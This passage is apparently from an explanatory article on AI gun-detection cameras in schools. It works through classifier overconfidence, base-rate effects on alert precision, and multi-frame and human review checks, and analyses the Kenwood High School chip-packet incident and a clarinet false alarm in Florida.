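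A classifier's calibration on familiar pictures is also a poor guide to its calibration on unfamiliar ones. In results published by Hein and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was right 91.1 per cent of the time on its own test pictures, with an average top score of 0.949, so by this rough check it was only slightly overconfident. On photographs of house numbers, for which it had no correct label, its average top score was still 0.80. Temperature scaling does not remove the effect in their theorem. If *T* = 10 reduces a lead of 20 to 2, multiplying the input by another factor of ten restores it.

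### Rejecting unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection adds the option of giving no label. A simple version uses the top confidence score, an approach that also appears in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021):

$$m(x) = \max_k p_k(x), \qquad \text{accept } x \text{ if } m(x) \ge \tau, \text{ otherwise reject it}$$

Developers can set the cut-off *τ* so that 95 per cent of familiar test pictures pass. Suppose this gives *τ* = 0.7. A crisp packet with raw scores of 1.2, 1 and 0.8 has a top score of 0.40, so the rule rejects it, but the ray gun has a top score of 0.84 and passes as a revolver.

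Hein and colleagues tested this rule on networks trained in the ordinary way and on networks trained with an extra step. That step takes pictures of smoothed noise, searches for small changes to each one that make the network most confident, and penalises that confidence. The table gives the share of unfamiliar pictures that wrongly passed, so lower is better.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar pictures | Ordinary training | With noise training |
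|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 37.4% | 31.3% |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 12.1% | 0.3% |
| Handwritten digits | Grey photographs | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 78.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Smoothed noise | 81.8% | 0.0% |

With digits, the rule worked well on pictures clearly unlike digits but poorly on letters, which look similar. With photographs and ordinary training, it failed on every kind of unfamiliar image tested, and noise passed even more often than CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs of other kinds of objects. Noise training fixed the easy cases, which were noise and house numbers. The perfect result on noise was expected because the network had been trained on the same kind, but it had not been trained on house numbers. The extra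 training made practically no difference on the CIFAR-100 photographs.

These results come from tiny pictures and old networks, and newer rules may do better. But the pattern is what one would expect with guns. A network can learn that white specks are unfamiliar without learning how a toy revolver differs from a real one. It needs hard negatives to learn that difference, and the image has to show it.

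In a detector with only "pistol" and "background" classes, accepting a pistol label only when the top score is at least *τ* is the same as raising the alarm threshold to *τ*. A separate measure of familiarity could use other information, such as the distance between an object's features and those of the training pictures, but a good replica would still be hard to detect this way because its features are close to a real pistol's.

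Rejecting unfamiliar images can also make a classifier miss real guns. A cut-off that passes 95 per cent of familiar pictures rejects the other 5 per cent, some of which may show guns. The share rejected could be much higher in a new building, where the camera, light and angle make everything less familiar, including the guns.

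## From a wrong score to a false alarm

A school's cameras produce millions of images a day. An image with a high gun score goes through several checks, some by software and some by people, before police are sent. How often a harmless object causes an alarm therefore depends on the classifier, the number of images and those checks.

### Why most alerts are false when guns are rare

Precision depends on recall (*R*), on the base rate *π*, which is the share of the examined images that really show a gun, and on the false-positive rate *F*, which is the share of gun-free images that the system reports:

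$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

The school district that includes Kenwood High School runs its gun detector on more than 7,000 cameras, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Suppose the detector makes one decision per camera per second for eight hours. That comes to

$$7{,}000 \times 8 \times 3{,}600 = 201{,}600{,}000$$

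decisions a day. If the detector wrongly reports one gun-free image in a million, it makes about 200 false reports. Now suppose that one camera also records a real gun for ten seconds, and the detector reports it in nine of the ten images. The base rate is about 5 in 100 million, and precision is 9/(9 + 202), or about 4 per cent. On a day when nobody shows a gun, it is zero.

The table compares this day with a laboratory test in which half of the images show a gun, with recall at 90 per cent in both cases.

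| False-positive rate | False reports a day | Precision in the laboratory test | Precision on the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 201,600 | 99.9% | 0.004% |
| 1 in a million | 202 | 99.9999% | 4.3% |
| 1 in 100 million | 2 | 99.999999% | 82% |

A laboratory test would need millions of gun-free images to distinguish the bottom two rows, and the tests described so far used hundreds. The Faster R-CNN detector of Olmos and colleagues reported guns in 57 of 304 gun-free pictures. At that rate, the 7,000 cameras would produce about 38 million false reports a day, though frames of an empty corridor are probably easier to classify correctly than the team's test pictures.

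Neighbouring frames are not independent, so the number of wrong decisions differs from the number of alarms. A pupil who stands still with a phone for a minute gives the detector 60 nearly identical images, and if the first scores above the threshold, most of the others will too. The 200 errors could come from 200 pupils, or from four who each stood in view for 50 seconds. Software that merges consecutive reports would send 200 alerts in the first case and four in the second. If the detector mistakes a wall bracket for a gun all day on one camera, it makes 28,800 wrong decisions, which alone give the whole district an error rate of one in 7,000.

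### Waiting for several frames

Olmos and colleagues made their system raise an alarm only after it detected a pistol in five consecutive frames. It raised the alarm in 27 of 30 scenes. Because all 30 contained a gun, the test measured how many guns the rule misses but not how many false alarms it prevents.

To see what it can prevent, let *p* be the chance that the detector reports a harmless object in one frame, and *r* the chance that it repeats the error in the next frame after making it once. The chance of an error in all of five given frames is

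$$p\,r^4$$

| Kind of error | *p* | *r* | All five frames wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent in each frame | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0000000001 |
| Flicker | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.00008 |
| Stable lookalike | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.008 |

The rule removes more than 99 per cent of the flickering errors but less than a fifth of the stable ones. Sensor noise causes flicker, and so can a reflection on a crisp packet that vanishes when the packet turns slightly. A clarinet held steadily against the shoulder looks much the same in frame five as in frame one, so requiring more frames adds little new evidence.

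The rule also misses some real guns, mostly those that are already hard to see. If the detector finds a gun in 90 per cent of frames and its errors are independent, the chance of five detections in a row within 25 frames is 99.8 per cent. If it finds the gun in only 60 per cent of frames, the chance falls to 57 per cent. Waiting longer gives the detector more chances to find a gun that is hard to see, and a person holding a phone may turn its broad face into view in that time, but it delays every true alarm.

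*MULTICAST*, the later system by Olmos, Pérez-Hernández and colleagues, uses time differently. Its last stage is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from one frame to the next and uses the positions of earlier detections to predict where the gun should appear. A detection that jumps across the picture is therefore suspect, but this check may not rule out a phone in a swinging hand, which moves as smoothly as a pistol. The researchers reported 80 per cent fewer false alarms than with Faster R-CNN alone. The LSTM does not explain the whole reduction, because the system also includes the second detector that rejected the drinking glass and the phone.

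### Adding a second model

Stable errors call for a check that uses different evidence. One candidate is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. If *f* is the compression and *g* the rebuilding, the reconstruction error for a crop *x* is

$$e(x) = \lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2$$

An autoencoder usually rebuilds images like its training pictures with less error than other images. Developers can therefore train one on the false reports from a particular building and discard any new detection with a low error, since it probably shows the same wall bracket again. This suits exactly the errors that get past the five-frame rule. But a crisp packet that no camera there has recorded before may have a high error and stay in the queue as a possible gun. A real pistol held in front of the bracket might have a low error,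 and the system would then discard the detection.

Developers can also train the autoencoder on pictures of guns and discard detections with a high error. That could remove the crisp packet, but a toy pistol would probably pass.

Any second check changes the odds that a report is correct by a simple factor:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of true reports passed}}{\text{share of false reports passed}}$$

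In the example above, the detector made 9 true reports and about 202 false ones. A second model that passes 95 per cent of the true reports and 10 per cent of the false ones would leave about 8.6 true reports and 20 false ones, raising precision from 4 to 30 per cent. A third model with the same rates would raise it to about 80 per cent, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the second's. Two networks trained on the same pistol pictures are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

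One advantage of using a vision-language model as a second checker is that it can answer "clarinet" instead of choosing between "pistol" and "background". Few published studies seem to have tested such models on false gun alerts, so it is unclear what shares of true and false alerts they would let through. Gavrikov and colleagues found that the wording of a question can change which cue a model uses, so developers would need to test the question as well as the model. If the model receives the same 19-pixel object as the detector, it has no more detail to work with.

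### What human reviewers decide

Both companies in the school cases also have people check the detections. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's monitoring staff review detections that reach a set threshold and pass some to school security staff, who decide whether to involve the police. ZeroEyes told The Washington Post that trained employees with military or law enforcement experience review its alerts before it sends them.

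How sure should a reviewer be before passing an image on? Let *P* be the probability that it shows a gun, *C*<sub>f</sub> the cost of passing on a harmless object and *C*<sub>m</sub> the cost of holding back a real gun. Passing the image on has the lower expected cost when (1 − *P*)*C*<sub>f</sub> is less than *P**C*<sub>m</sub>, or

$$P > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If missing a gun is 99 times as bad as a false alert, the reviewer should forward any image with more than a 1 per cent chance of showing a gun. The reviewer should therefore forward even an image that is 95 per cent likely to be harmless. This means most alerts can be false even when human review works as intended.

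The companies' statements fit this rule. Omnilert, quoted in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, calls missing a real gun "the worst possible outcome". Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, told The Washington Post that school and police officials want an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt".

However, the harm from a false alert depends on what happens next. Sending a picture to another reviewer takes a few seconds, but sending armed officers to a group of teenagers could get someone killed. Each reviewer can reasonably treat a false alert as minor if the next person will catch it, but nobody checks the decision of the last person in the chain.

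Human reviewers are also less independent of the software than a second model could be, because they know it has reported a gun. Chad Marlow, who has studied school security systems for the American Civil Liberties Union, told the Post that reviewers under time pressure will err towards calling an object a weapon. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned of the opposite danger, "alarm fatigue", in which repeated false alerts make people take real ones less seriously. Both effects are plausible, perhaps for different people. A company reviewer sees each image as a possible emergency, while a school official who has received hundreds of harmless alerts may barely look at the next one.

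Lowering the threshold lets more doubtful images through, but even at a threshold of zero, a system cannot detect a gun that the camera did not record. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, which had Omnilert's system. The company said the gun was not visible to the camera, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*.

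### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

After football practice, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were eating Doritos outside the school while they waited for a ride home. Omnilert's software flagged a possible gun in Allen's hand. The company's monitoring team looked at the image, agreed that it resembled a gun and forwarded it to the school system, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*.

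The times below come from the district's statement, except for the dispatch at 7.21 p.m., which IBTimes UK takes from the students' legal complaint.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7.05 to 7.06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police officer review it and cancel it |
| 7.17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
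| 7.21 p.m. | Police send officers to the school |
| 7.23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, according to the complaint summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026). The officers ordered all four students to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon, and one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

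By then, the school system's reviewers had known for 17 minutes that there was no gun. Under district rules, the safety department reviews each alert and calls the police if it finds a real threat. Principals receive alerts and cancellations only for information. According to the district, the principal at Kenwood did not know that the department had cancelled the alert.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and gave a more detailed explanation, which The Baltimore Banner quotes. The principal received the alert as a text message, followed its link to the video, then paused and enlarged the image. The investigators wrote that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal told them that she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

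The students' lawyers instead claim that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News. IBTimes UK reports that their complaint alleges she opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, took a screenshot of Allen and sent it to the resource officer. Her message added that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of an Ars Technica article. If she wrote that, the doubt seems to have been lost before the officers arrived.

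The same summary says that the principal had received no Omnilert training. Investigators heard that administrators had been trained in person, but could not confirm it because nobody produced attendance records, according to The Baltimore Banner.

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people get alerts, and simple arithmetic supports the idea. If each of *n* recipients independently has a 2 per cent chance of missing a cancellation and acting on the original alert, the chance that at least one does so is

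$$1 - 0.98^n$$

which is 26 per cent for 15 people and 10 per cent for five. The 2 per cent is only an illustration. The inspector general also recommended training twice a year and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone views an alert in the same format. An app would not have helped the resource officer, though, if all he had was a screenshot. A screenshot stays the same when somebody cancels the alert it came from.

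### The packet, the light or the hand

Everything after 7.06 p.m. was a failure of communication. The part involving the classifier was over by 7.04, and public explanations of that part conflict.

A spokesperson for Omnilert told The Baltimore Banner that the software's mistake came from unusual lighting, the crisp packet's colouring and the way Allen was holding it. The inspector general concluded that the system had detected a threat in "the student's hand movement, including its position and angle", and not in the crisp packet. Investigators described an unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers, held at a slight angle near the hip or pocket.

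Both accounts mention how Allen held the packet, so they are more similar than they seem, but neither comes with a test of the model. A person might notice a gun-like hand in a picture while the network's score depends mostly on a bright crease in the foil. The inspector general's description also includes an object protruding from the hand, so the packet could still have contributed to the score. The word "movement" may also be inaccurate, because the software searches individual frames, according to The Baltimore Banner, and a single frame records only a position.

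Omnilert could settle much of this by testing edited copies of the original frame. Its engineers could replace the packet with a plain grey shape, alter only the fingers, or remove only the reflections, and record how the gun score changes each time. If the score stayed high without the packet, the inspector general's explanation would look right. No public account mentions such a test, and the company has declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy.

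People disagreed about the image too. The spokesperson said it still looked like a gun to most people, even once they knew it was not. Allen, who was shown the image by police, said, "It looked like a bag of chips." The three officials who cancelled the alert recognised a crisp packet within two minutes, according to the complaint. Omnilert had also sent a short video, so they had more to go on than a single frame. The still image may have been ambiguous, and the video may have made clear what the object was.

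The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes Omnilert's claim that its software distinguishes guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects. The claim suggests that Omnilert trained the software on hard negatives, but we can't tell from it whether the training pictures included crisp packets, or how often the software makes the distinction correctly.

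The four students are Black, and Allen's family suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none because, The Baltimore Banner reports, the software does not consider a person's race or gender and focuses solely on a moving object. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a network with no label for race still receives pixels that record skin tone, and its error rates could differ between groups without anyone intending it. Checking for a difference would take many matched pairs of images, as with the thermometer photographs, and the published accounts describe no such comparison. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the students had been white, which testing the software could not answer.

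### The lawsuit and the 99 per cent claim

The students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and police officers. According to *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026), the complaint accuses school officials of having "unleashed this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols" against false alerts. The students want damages and an order that stops the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures.

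In October 2025, Omnilert said that its system "operated as designed", but its response to the lawsuit was more apologetic. The company told WMAR-2 News that what happened to the students should not have happened, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It also pointed out that school staff had cancelled the alert in about two minutes. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The complaint, citing the inspector general, says more than 99 per cent of the district's alerts were false positives that did not require a police response, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. The New Republic repeats the figure as the inspector general's own finding. But The Baltimore Banner, which reported on the investigation a year earlier, gives the narrower result that fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts the district had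 received since 2023 required staff to notify the police.

An alert that does not require the police is not necessarily false. The camera might have recorded an officer's pistol, a theatre prop or a realistic toy, and the district had warned people not to bring weapon lookalikes to school. Police also sometimes respond to an alert and find no weapon. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, an Omnilert alert sent officers to Parkville High School in the same district. Staff moved students while police searched the building, but the officers found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

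We therefore can't tell from the figure The Baltimore Banner reports how many alerts were false. The share of false alerts was probably very high, because real guns are rare in schools, but we could calculate it only if the district published what each alert showed.

A detector can be extremely selective and still have a precision of only 1 per cent, with 99 per cent of its alerts false, if images containing guns are rare enough. With a gun in view for ten seconds a day, as in the earlier example, even that precision would require a detector about 200,000 times as likely to report an image with a gun as one without.

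Lon Engel, the students' lawyer, told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. If each camera makes one decision per second for eight hours a day, that is one false alert per 17 million decisions. Engel's figure comes from one side in a lawsuit, but it would add up to about 2,200 over a 180-day school year, which is at least consistent with "thousands of alerts". His figure does not measure the classifier's own error rate, because Omnilert's reviewers remove some false detections before the district receives an alert.

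If the alleged 90 per cent confidence score were calibrated, about nine in ten alerts with that score would show a gun. This is hard to reconcile with a system in which fewer than one alert in a hundred needs the police, unless most alerts have much lower scores or show guns that pose no threat. A single score is not enough to establish whether either explanation is correct.

### Lawton Chiles Middle School, 9 December 2025

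ZeroEyes reported a man in camouflage inside a school in Oviedo, Florida, pointing a suspected weapon down a corridor as if he were aiming a rifle from his shoulder. The school went into lockdown, and an officer searched classrooms without finding the man or hearing any disturbance. Dispatchers then looked at the image more closely and told him that the rifle might be a band instrument. In the band room, where students were hiding, he found a pupil who had a clarinet and was dressed as a military character from the film *Red One* for a Christmas costume day. The Washington Post based this account largely on the police report.

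Alaimo said the pupil appeared to be aiming the clarinet at a door and strongly resembled "a shooter about to do something bad". He denied ZeroEyes had made an error and said sending police was better than not sending them. The principal's letter asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school. The pupil told the officer he had not realised he was holding the clarinet that way.

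The description in the alert suggests three possible cues: a long dark object, a shooting posture and military clothing. The network's final layer could have added up evidence from all three, or the object alone might have been enough, since a clarinet is a dark tube with metal parts. But the description reflects what a person thought the image showed, and nobody outside the company can tell which cues raised the network's score. ZeroEyes could test this with photographs of the same pupil holding the clarinet in the normal playing position, then aiming it in ordinary clothes, then aiming it in costume.

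The ZeroEyes employees who reviewed the image passed it on, although dispatchers later found signs of an instrument in it. At least some evidence against a rifle was therefore visible without a sharper camera. But the dispatchers had more time, and they may have known by then that the officer had found nothing, which would have made a harmless explanation more likely. ZeroEyes' defence is consistent with the cost rule above. If its reviewers should pass on anything that might be a shooter, this image qualified. But the same defence would apply to many other false alerts, so it is not evidence that the software or the reviewers are accurate.

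An earlier false report of a rifle by ZeroEyes sent a high school in Clute, Texas, into lockdown in 2023, according to the Post. The company says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. To judge the system's precision, readers would also need the company to publish its false alerts from the same period, and judging its recall would require a count of the guns it missed.

Reports about school security sometimes discuss these systems alongside Evolv's walk-through scanners, which use sensors other than cameras. When one of those scanners stops a pupil over a harmless object, the error is not evidence of how image classifiers respond to shape, reflections or posture, and should not count as one of their mistakes.
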